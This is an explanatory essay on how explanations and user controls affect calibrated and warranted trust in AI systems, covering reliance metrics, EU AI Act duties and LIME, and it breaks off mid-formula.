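# Explainability and User Control as Ways to Build Trust in AI Systems

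## What trust in an AI system is, and when it is unwarranted

Designers try to build trust in AI systems through explainability and user control. An explainable system gives users information about why or how it produced an output. A tool that scores loan applicants might list the facts that lowered an applicant's score. User control lets people change, direct, approve, stop or undo what a system does. A loan officer may be able to adjust the score, or a traveller may have to approve each payment before it is made by an AI agent, a system that carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Both appear in public policy. The European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, set out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), include human agency and oversight, and transparency, which covers explainability.

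In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists and engineers studied why operators of aircraft and industrial plants relied on some automatic controllers and ignored others, and they came to see trust as part of the reason. AI researchers have since adopted most of the vocabulary of that work.

More trust in an AI system does not always benefit its users. Extra trust in a poor system leaves them worse off. Even if the system is good, trust based on something other than its quality may mislead them once that quality changes. Evaluating an explanation or control therefore requires a way to assess how much trust the system deserves and where users' trust comes from.

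### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers most often use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on automatic machinery. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and could be harmed. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can therefore trust it only if she regards a default as both undesirable and possible. Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task, because the participants have nothing at stake.

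Reliance is the act of following a system's output or handing it a task. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act or the act itself. Lee and See distinguished these using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice from someone they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

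Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whether or not anyone notices it, and it is always relative to a task. Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, which may be to give correct answers, to protect privacy or not to discriminate. A person can therefore trust a program for some tasks and distrust it for others. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones.

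Lee and See identify three bases on which people trust a machine. *Performance* is what the machine does, now and in the past, including how reliable it is and how well it achieves the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. Someone deciding whether to trust a program that looks for tumours in scans could ask how many tumours it has missed (performance), which parts of the image affect its result (process) and whether its makers meant it for screening healthy people or for patients already suspected of having a tumour (purpose). People also infer one basis from another, for instance by guessing how a machine works from how well it has performed. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases, but can collapse quickly when it has only one.

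Explanations mostly supply information about process. They can lead to what Jacovi and colleagues call *intrinsic* trust, in which the user understands the system's true reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from outward behaviour, such as test results, a record in use or the verdict of an expert who has examined the system. On their account, explanation cannot give intrinsic trust to a layperson who has no idea what sound reasoning about the task would look like, however simple the model. Purpose raises a separate difficulty with assistants that act on a user's behalf. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust in competence from trust that the assistant and its developer share the user's interests.

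### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means trusting a system more than is warranted, and under-trust means trusting it less. Lee and See open their review with accidents that over-trust helped cause. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust does less visible damage, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and the mills lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

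*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) gives everyday examples of over-trust and under-trust: a driver follows a navigation system that is plainly wrong, and a person wrongly disregards an autopilot's warning. With AI assistants, the harms go beyond bad decisions. According to Manzini and colleagues, users who over-trust an assistant may disclose private information or be manipulated, while those who under-trust it miss out on productivity gains. Under-trust can also begin after people see a system make a mistake, as in algorithm aversion, where they choose a human's forecast over an algorithm's more accurate one.

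Over-reliance is following the system in a case where it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it in a case where it is right. Over-trust makes over-reliance more likely, but lowering trust in general would be a mistake. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that people who trust less will also rely less on good advice. To avoid over-reliance, people need to recognise a reason not to rely on the system in the particular case.

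A 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, described by Lee and See, supports this. It compared people with high and low scores on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers 18.7 per cent. The finding concerns automation of the early 1990s and should not carry much weight alone, but it is a reason not to mistake a trusting temperament for over-trust.

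### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when its level matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is under-trust. They also assess trust by its resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes, so with poor resolution a large drop in capability brings only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time, rather than that of the whole system over the long run.

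All of these compare one quantity with another, but Jacovi and colleagues classify trust by its cause. They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* if something else does.

Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose a program answers tax questions correctly four times out of five. One user expects exactly that accuracy because she finds the colours of the program's logo reassuring, and she double-checks the answers about as often as she should. Her trust matches the program's accuracy, so it is calibrated, but it is unwarranted because the accuracy had no part in producing it. Jacovi and colleagues note that a trustworthy system can receive unwarranted trust, and that such trust will not be betrayed. But if the company releases a cheaper version under the same logo that is right only three times out of five, her trust will stay the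 same and she will over-trust the program by twenty percentage points. If the new version were instead right nineteen times out of twenty, she would under-trust it.

Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated. Another user checks a sample of answers each month and revises his opinion accordingly, but he always overestimates the accuracy by ten points. His trust is warranted because the program's quality causes it. He makes more mistakes than the first user with the old version and fewer with the new one.

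A practical test follows from the causal definition, and Jacovi and colleagues give it in three steps:

1. Measure how much a user trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for example by degrading its predictions, improving them or replacing the model with an oracle.
3. Measure the trust again. The amount of change indicates how far the trust was warranted.

The test works only if everything else the user sees stays the same. Their example of a polished interface shows why comparing products is not enough. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two go together across the market. Someone who judges by polish will then tend to trust the better systems more, and may even show good resolution in Lee and See's sense. An experimenter would discover that the model's quality plays no part in this trust only by changing the model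 and leaving the interface unchanged. They cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues (2018) in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

The test can mislead if it allows too little time. Few users can observe a system's quality directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes them as relying on cues, which may be first-hand experience for one person and a certification label for another. If the system gets worse, the person with experience may notice within the hour, but the person relying on the label will notice only when the certifier re-examines the system and withdraws the label, which may take a year. A short laboratory test would find no change in that person's trust, just as it would for someone who trusts the system because they like its logo, even though trust based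 on the label does depend on quality, through the certifier.

Trust based on a brand is an even harder case. If the user likes the logo because the company's earlier products were accurate, her trust has some connection with quality. Jacovi and colleagues classify this as trust in people, which reaches the system only by proxy, and hold that their definition of warrant does not apply to it. Their definition therefore probably leaves out much everyday trust in AI products.

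Later papers often merge warranted and calibrated trust. The merger starts in the 2021 paper itself, which says that other authors sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated". Wischnewski and colleagues write that trust should be calibrated or warranted and give one definition for both. Scharowski and colleagues go further and say that trust is warranted when the AI is trustworthy, which would make the logo-lover's trust warranted until the day of the new release. The distinction matters for explanations and controls because either might bring a user's trust to the right level by accident. A confident-sounding explanation that raises everyone's trust by the same amount, whether the system is good or bad, will still improve calibration among people who under-trust a good system.

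Many experiments cannot even show whether trust is calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues searched for studies that compared users' trust with the system's actual ability, and kept 96 out of more than 1,000 papers. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because whether a rise in trust is appropriate depends on how good the system is. None of the 96 studies took place in the field.

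### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Many researchers write their own for a single study or ask just one question, which makes results hard to compare. The most common ready-made questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, dates from 2000 and concerns automation in general. It has twelve items, seven about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve, assuming that distrust is simply the lack of trust.

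Scharowski and colleagues tested that assumption with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy AI and then filled in the questionnaire. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale. Averaging may therefore hide a real difference, because a hopeful but watchful user and an indifferent one can get the same middling score. Visser and colleagues think the watchful user's combination of high trust and high distrust may protect people from over-reliance, though they concede that psychologists have done little to test whether the two are separate dimensions. The participants in the questionnaire study also had nothing at stake, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard it is debatable how much trust there was to measure.

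Researchers can instead observe what people do, by counting how often participants agree with the AI's advice or change an answer after seeing it. This measures reliance, although some papers confusingly call it "behavioural trust". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. Schlicker and colleagues add social conformity to these factors. Someone who trusts a system highly may still do a task themselves because an error would be disastrous, and someone with a deadline may accept advice they doubt. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

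Experiments that measure both find that what people say about relying on an AI system only partly matches what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a reliance questionnaire and how often they followed the system's recommendations. The scores therefore account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

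In an earlier experiment, Schemmer and colleagues found a sharper difference between how much people said they trusted an AI system and how they used its advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a text classifier. For half of the participants, the words that had influenced the classifier were also highlighted in the review. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, people who saw highlights switched in 38.87 per cent of cases, and the others in 29.59 per cent. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without. The difference in switching was only just significant (p = 0.05), but a researcher who used only the trust questionnaire would have missed it.

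### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI does not show whether the advice they accepted was correct. Until recently, most researchers therefore counted acceptances of correct and incorrect advice separately. Schemmer and colleagues object that these counts do not distinguish persuasion from coincidence. A participant who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have abandoned a correct answer because of it, or may have had the same wrong answer from the start.

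Their remedy is to make people answer twice, once before the advice and once after, and to keep only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Two ratios summarise what happens:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the user switches to the correct advice ÷ all cases in which the user is first wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the user keeps the correct answer ÷ all cases in which the user is first right and the AI wrong.

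RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means under-reliance, a low RSR means over-reliance, and a user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

An invented example shows why two numbers are better than one. A user answers a series of yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system. In 30 cases, the user's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and the user switches in 24 of them. In 10 cases, the user's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and the user keeps their answer in 4 of them. The designers then add an intervention, and the right-hand column shows the results for the same cases.

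| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User first wrong, AI right: user switches | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| User first right, AI wrong: user holds firm | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correct final answers | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| AI's answer accepted | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Accuracy has risen by one answer, from 70 to 72.5 per cent, so a report of the experiment could truthfully say that the intervention improved decisions. But over-reliance has also risen. The user has become more inclined to accept whatever the AI proposes, which raises accuracy because the AI is right in three quarters of these cases. Accepting every proposal unchecked would have done better still, with 30 correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that an intervention can raise decision quality solely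 by making people follow more recommendations.

The gain also depends on the mix of cases. When RAIR rises by 0.10 and RSR falls by 0.20, accuracy over such disagreements rises only if the AI is right in more than two thirds of them. If the proportions are reversed, so that the AI is right in 10 cases and the user in 30, the same changes in behaviour cut correct answers from 20 to 15. A designer who had looked only at accuracy in the first setting would have no warning of this loss.

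*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar when it experimentally compared a single fused piece of AI advice with advice broken down by type of input. The more detailed advice improved the overall score for appropriate reliance, but people overrode wrong advice less often.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the two ratios to advice from large language models and adds a third that can reveal the problem on its own: the rate at which people accept correct advice divided by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. A value of 1 means that they accept both equally often. In the invented example, this ratio falls from 1.33 (0.80 ÷ 0.60) to 1.13 (0.90 ÷ 0.80), so the user has become worse at telling good advice from bad even though the score improved.

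Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by behaviour. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure. Two experiments can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour because they count cases differently. For example, if the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the case counts as over-reliance under the traditional measure, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

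The two ratios have limitations. They require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people see the recommendation before they have formed a view. Asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it, which would make them look more self-reliant than they are at work. The ratios also require a known right answer, which personal or moral questions often lack. Finally, studies seldom test the people whose reliance matters. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

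### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that all talk of trust in AI rests on a category error. On their view, which Manzini and colleagues summarise, trusting someone involves beliefs about their motives, values or commitments. One trusts a friend to keep a promise because the friend is well disposed or has given their word, and if the friend fails one feels betrayed. An AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so it can neither earn trust nor betray it. People can only rely on it, as they rely on a stool to hold their weight, an example Jacovi and colleagues take from the philosopher Annette Baier. ("Reliance" here means an expectation based on past regularity, and is not the behaviour that experimenters count.)

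One reply is based on uncertainty. Reliance in the philosophers' sense suits things that behave with law-like regularity, and Manzini and colleagues argue that AI systems often do not. They are complex and opaque, learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, and sometimes act against their developers' intentions. A user who depends on one accepts a risk that calculation cannot remove, and such uncertainty is part of trust. The argument is only partly convincing, because a farmer who plants in hope of rain also depends on something uncertain but does not trust the weather. The reply does establish that AI meets the conditions in Lee and See's definition, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability and does not mention motives.

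Another reply starts from how users experience the relationship. Manzini and colleagues observe that people often know they are not dealing with a moral agent and still experience the relationship as one of trust, especially when the system behaves like a human. Jacovi and colleagues accommodate this by limiting their account to systems to which users attribute intent. A philosopher can answer that people may be mistaken about what they are doing, and that feeling betrayed by a machine does not mean it betrayed them. That seems right, but people still experience the relationship as trust. If they take the same attitude towards a chatbot as they would towards an adviser, they become vulnerable in the same ways, and no one can use a theory that rules out this attitude to judge when it is excessive.

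The objection is most useful for thinking about blame. Some philosophers accept that people trust AI only indirectly, by trusting those who designed, built or tested it. Developers do have motives and make commitments, so when a system fails someone who trusted it, they are the ones who could have betrayed that person's trust. Manzini and colleagues think this raises the question of how much responsibility developers should accept.

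## The two kinds of intervention and the argument for each

Advice to developers on earning users' trust usually recommends explanation and control together, and already did so in 2019. The *People + AI Guidebook* (Google PAIR, 2019), a manual for product designers, has one chapter on explaining a system and another on feedback and control. In the same year, a European Commission expert group issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the source of the seven requirements mentioned earlier. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) still uses those requirements to define a trustworthy large language model, although they predate the rise of such models. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025), a 2020 technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC covers both explainability and controllability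 as ways to establish trust in AI.

*The Role of User Control in Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Effectiveness* (Oz, Karran and colleagues, 2024) starts from reports that experts often override an AI system's suggestions and make worse decisions as a result. It attributes this to poor compatibility between the experts and the system, and names the same two interventions, more user control and better explanation, as the primary ways to improve it. It adds that research on explanation is vast, while the effects of different kinds and degrees of control are less well understood.

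Users say they want both explanation and control. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes to rate the importance of twelve features of a recommender system, six about explanation and six about control. Ten of the twelve had a median rating of 4 out of 5. An explanation of the criteria behind a result had the highest median, 5, and results that matched the student's self-assessment had the lowest, 3. The students had no working system to try, so the survey records what they expected to value and cannot show whether either kind of feature would change their trust.

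### What designers and lawmakers want from each

An explanation gives the user grounds for judging an output. In *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook, a running app suggests an evening route and warns that its recommendations do not include street-light data. The runner then knows what the app lacks and can check the lighting herself. Google PAIR advises against a bare "Be careful on your evening run", which would give her nothing to check. It wants explanations to calibrate trust, so that users know when to accept a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. An explanation therefore succeeds when it lowers trust in a doubtful prediction.

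Controls limit what users stand to lose and let them correct errors. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* recommends letting people edit an output, erase earlier choices, reset the system to its non-personalised version, switch it off or do the task by hand. It says people are likely to want control most when they enjoy a task, feel personally responsible for the outcome, face high stakes or have preferences that are hard to put into words. The chapter also says that users with the right level of control are more likely to trust the system, which is a simpler claim than the one for explanations. It leaves open whether the system deserves the extra trust.

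The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes both ideas legal duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, stop the system, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Article 86 gives a right to explanation to people affected by a decision, who may never have used the system. A rejected job applicant, for instance, can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

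Trust is at most an indirect aim of these articles. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an explanation under Article 86 may help the applicant most by giving her grounds to challenge the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the part that contains them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), that part will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Article 86 is outside the postponed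 part, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules for classifying them.

### The argument for explanation

Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a loan and gives a missed payment as the main reason. The argument that this will help a loan officer trust the program to the right degree has four premises:

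1. The explanation is faithful: the missed payment really did drive the recommendation.
2. The officer reads the explanation and understands it.
3. Her understanding lets her tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. She may know, for example, that the bank recorded the payment as missed by mistake.
4. Her trust moves accordingly, so that she trusts the unsound recommendations less and the sound ones at least as much as before.

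Her trust can rise well before the argument is complete. If she understands a faithful explanation, she may find its clarity reassuring even though she doesn't know whether one missed payment should count for so much. She may not even need to read it. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, attribute some over-trust to an "explainability heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume a system is capable because it can explain itself, without considering the explanation's content. This kind of trust rises whether the recommendation is good or bad.

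Designers can easily assume that users will read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a user study of decision support whose planners expected participants to look at every explanation in detail, but the participants did not. This result led the researchers to doubt whether people need to read an explanation in detail to get something useful from it. That doubt seems fair, since one highlighted word can reveal that a program has mistaken one customer for another. The argument for explanations should then require only that users take in the part that matters.

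An unfaithful explanation can improve a decision without showing how the program works. If the program cites a missed payment that played no part in its calculation, the loan officer can still look up the payment and make a better decision about the loan. But if she concludes that the program weighs payment histories sensibly, she trusts it for a false reason, and that trust may mislead her about the next applicant.

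Because each premise depends on the one before, modest losses add up. Take 100 wrong recommendations that the officer would accept if she had no explanations, and suppose that:

- the explanations faithfully expose the fault in 80 of them;
- she reads 60 per cent of those 80 with enough care, which leaves 48;
- she recognises the fault in half of the 48, which leaves 24;
- she lowers her trust enough to reject three quarters of the 24, which leaves 18.

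The figures are invented, but none of them is especially pessimistic, and the explanations still save her from only 18 errors in 100. Any general increase in trust from the mere presence of explanations also affects how she responds to every recommendation. If that increase leads her to accept more than 18 other wrong recommendations that she would have rejected without explanations, the explanations have increased her over-reliance.

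The last premise can also fail in the opposite direction, leaving the user with too little trust. An officer who spots one absurd reason may distrust all of the program's recommendations, including the many it gets right, even though she has understood the explanation and detected a real error.

### The argument for control

The argument for control starts from the user's reluctance:

1. People withhold trust partly because they cannot intervene when the system goes wrong.
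2. Being able to intervene makes them willing to use it.
3. The control has an effect, and people use it.
4. Using it improves the results or teaches them how good the system is.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2024), in *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, provide some support for the opening premise. They suspected that people who seem to dislike algorithms may really dislike what often comes with them, such as a loss of control. In three preregistered experiments with 1,192 people, they separated the choice between a human and an algorithm from the benefits offered and the control users kept. They concluded that benefits and control determine whether people accept an automated decision, and that it matters little who or what makes it. This support is indirect, because acceptance is closer to reliance than to trust.

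The step from control to willingness does not require any change in trust at all. Suppose an AI agent can book a traveller's trains. A correct booking saves her time worth 10 euros, and a wrong one costs her 190 euros. If *p* is the probability that a booking is right, *b* the benefit of a right one and *L* the loss from a wrong one, handing over the task pays when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* ÷ (*b* + *L*).

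She should use the agent only if it is right more than 95 per cent of the time (190 ÷ 200). She thinks, correctly, that it is right 90 per cent of the time, so she books for herself. The company then adds a cancellation button that cuts the loss from a wrong booking to 40 euros. The threshold falls to 80 per cent (40 ÷ 50), and she starts using the agent. This is sensible, even though her opinion of its accuracy has not changed.

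Lee and See's definition of trust concerns situations in which a person could be harmed, so a control that removes most of the possible harm also removes most of the need for trust. Researchers who see more people use a system after adding a control therefore cannot conclude that trust has risen, and need to measure trust separately from use.

The traveller's decision is sensible only if the control works and she uses it in time. If she notices half of the wrong bookings before the deadline, her average loss per wrong booking is 115 euros and the threshold is 92 per cent (115 ÷ 125). An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time is below that, so she would do better to book for herself. If the button does nothing, the threshold is back at 95 per cent. In both cases she may feel as safe as she would if the control protected her fully.

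Oz and colleagues designed an experiment to test the feeling of control separately from any effect on the AI's output. Participants forecast demand for ice cream over 70 rounds with suggestions from an AI system. One group, but not the other, sets three forecasting parameters before each suggestion. These settings don't affect the suggestions, which everyone can override. In a pilot, people who chose settings changed the suggestions by 128 units on average, compared with 149 for the others. With only two people in each group, the pilot provides almost no evidence about people in general. If a larger trial finds the same gap, the settings will have made people more accepting of the suggestions without improving them. But Oz and colleagues also expect that thinking about the parameters will help people notice the AI's large errors, which occur in 15 of the rounds.

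Evidence is mixed on whether real controls improve results. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert) compared manual and automated ways of improving a prediction model's training data in a study with 74 healthcare experts. Direct control over the data significantly improved the model's performance. *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse among customers of an automated investment adviser. Customers with control paid more attention and were more engaged, but they often rebalanced their portfolios by hand, which systematically undermined the algorithm's performance. The results probably differ because of what the users know. A clinician may recognise a faulty patient record that a model cannot, while few private investors can regularly beat the algorithm they are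 correcting.

Unlike explanation alone, control can change how much trust the system deserves. If users correct its errors and the results improve, an initially premature rise in trust may turn out to be justified. If their corrections make the results worse, trust rises while quality falls. Even a real improvement does not ensure that trust is calibrated unless users see how their changes turn out. Someone who edits every sales forecast but never learns the actual figures can base their trust only on a sense of involvement.

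In either argument, the early premises can therefore be enough to show that people will trust the system more, or use it more. All four premises are needed to show that trust will become calibrated in the way the argument describes. If one is false, trust can reach the right level only by luck, as it did for the user who liked her tax program's logo.

### Borderline cases

Google PAIR counts confidence scores, such as "poison oak (80%)" in a plant-identification app, as explanations. Strictly speaking, the score does not explain the answer, because it does not show why or how the app chose poison oak. It estimates how likely the answer is to be right, which is closer to what the user wants to know. If the score is accurate, meaning that answers marked 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time, users no longer have to work out whether an answer is sound from the reasons for it, which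 is the hardest step in the argument for explanations. They must still notice the score, understand it and adjust their trust. Google PAIR warns that novices may not know whether 80 per cent is high or low for the purpose, and that a misleadingly high figure may lead people to accept a result blindly. Confidence scores are best treated as closely related to explanations and tested in the same way.

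Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the system to give another output, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Some interfaces let users change the inputs themselves and watch the result. Google PAIR treats this kind of experiment as explanation too. For example, someone who suspects that leaf colour caused the plant app's error can change the lighting and take another photograph. Changing the inputs gives users control only if the new output can take effect. A loan officer who moves an income slider has only an explanation if the recommendation on file stays the same, but she has a control if she can save the new one. The plant photographer has both, because she may learn what caused the error and then act on the app's second answer.

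Users can also control the explanation alone. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette and colleagues (2025) study explanations that appear either automatically or when a consumer asks for them, with more or less detail. This control may help people find an explanation they can follow, but it does not protect them from a bad recommendation, so it belongs to the argument for explanation rather than the argument for user control.

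Some designs make people wait, or give their own answer, before they see the AI's advice. In a thesis on friction in AI interfaces, Malaguti (2024) suggests that deliberate friction can counter the complacency that overly smooth systems encourage. A delay belongs to neither category, because it doesn't explain the output or give users power over it, and if anything it takes away some of their freedom. It can still support both by giving people time to read an explanation or decide whether to intervene. The approval step in a payment agent combines friction with control, since it pauses the payment and lets the user refuse it.

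### Other reasons for trusting a system

Explanations and controls are two of many influences on trust. Liao and Sundar organise these influences in a model called MATCH, which draws on research into how people judge websites. In this model, an AI system's trustworthiness depends on its ability, the good intentions behind it and the integrity of its process, which correspond to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process. Users judge these qualities from *trustworthiness cues*, meaning anything in the system that contributes to their judgement. Cues come from the content the AI produces, information about the model (*transparency*) and the ways people can interact with it (*interaction*). People either examine a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, and they tend to apply a heuristic when they lack the ability or motivation to examine the cue carefully.

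Explanations are a transparency cue, as are accuracy figures and documentation. Customisation falls under interaction, along with the look of the app and the choice of a chatbot as the medium. Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if the creators use it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. Because of the last condition, a cue can be warranted for one group of users but not for another.

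Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary symptom checker used by a patient, Eric, and a doctor, Jessie. The app explains each diagnosis by showing which symptoms counted most. They think this explanation is very likely to calibrate Jessie's trust, since she can judge the medical reasoning, and unlikely to calibrate Eric's. They think customisation is more likely to calibrate Eric's trust than Jessie's, because he will probably use the settings and see some of their effects, while she may only know that the settings exist and infer that the makers mean well. These ratings are reasoned guesses based on earlier research, not measurements, but they suggest that explanations and controls can suit different users of the same system.

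Accuracy fits neither category because it is part of what makes a system trustworthy. A published accuracy figure is a cue to that quality, but it does not explain a particular diagnosis or let the patient change it.

A human-like manner does not show that a model is trustworthy. Liao and Sundar classify the app's chatbot and sleek design as irrelevant to the model's trustworthiness, though both may strongly affect Eric's trust. They suggest making such features less prominent while new users are forming an opinion, or reminding people that the design comes from a template.

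When users rely on a certificate, their trust is only as well founded as the certifier's work. Liao and Sundar expect a certificate from the company's own review board to calibrate Eric's trust well, but they assume that the company is truthful. To guard against untruthful companies, they recommend cues that take substantial resources to produce, such as certification by established boards and customisation features, because they expect makers of poor systems to find these harder to fake. This reasoning fits independent audits better than customisation, because a working control may take months to build, but a slider connected to nothing takes very little work, and users may need many attempts to tell them apart.

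## How explanations are made, and whether they are true of the system

The argument for explanation depends on explanations being faithful, meaning that they give the real reasons for a system's output. If a bank's program lists a missed payment as the main reason for refusing a loan, the missed payment must have been the main cause of the refusal. How likely an explanation is to be faithful depends on how it was made. Some explanations come from measuring how a system behaves, while others are text that the system generates along with its answer.

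### Kinds of explanation

Users mostly see six kinds of explanation. The table shows how each might look to someone who was denied a loan, and what would make it faithful to the system.

| Kind | What the applicant reads | It is faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Your missed payment counted most, then your new job." | the program's score depends on those facts to roughly that degree |
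| Counterfactual | "With 4,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan." | the program approves the changed application |
| Examples | "Three past borrowers like you did not repay." | the program used those cases, or treats them as similar to hers |
| Confidence | "80 per cent certain." | the figure is the program's own estimate |
| Cited sources | A link to the bank's lending policy | the document shaped the answer |
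| Written reasons | A paragraph of prose from a language model | the reasons in it led to the answer |

Some kinds of explanation are much easier to check than others. Anyone who can run the program can test a counterfactual by submitting the application with the stated changes. A reader can open a cited document and see whether it supports the answer, but this does not show that the system used the document. A system may find documents first and write its answer from them, or it may write the answer first and then look for something to cite.

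Feature importance and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rejected job applicant. In the counterfactual, she would have got an interview if her CV had also included the programming language Python. In the feature importance ranking, Python is below several other items. Both can be true, because the ranking concerns her score and the counterfactual concerns the decision. If she works on the top-ranked items, she may raise her score and still be rejected.

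### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a widely known way to produce feature importances. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. It treats the system as a black box, so it needs only to send inputs and read the outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
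2. Create many variants with some parts removed, and record the system's output for each.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to those outputs, so that errors on close variants count for more. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation ξ of an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

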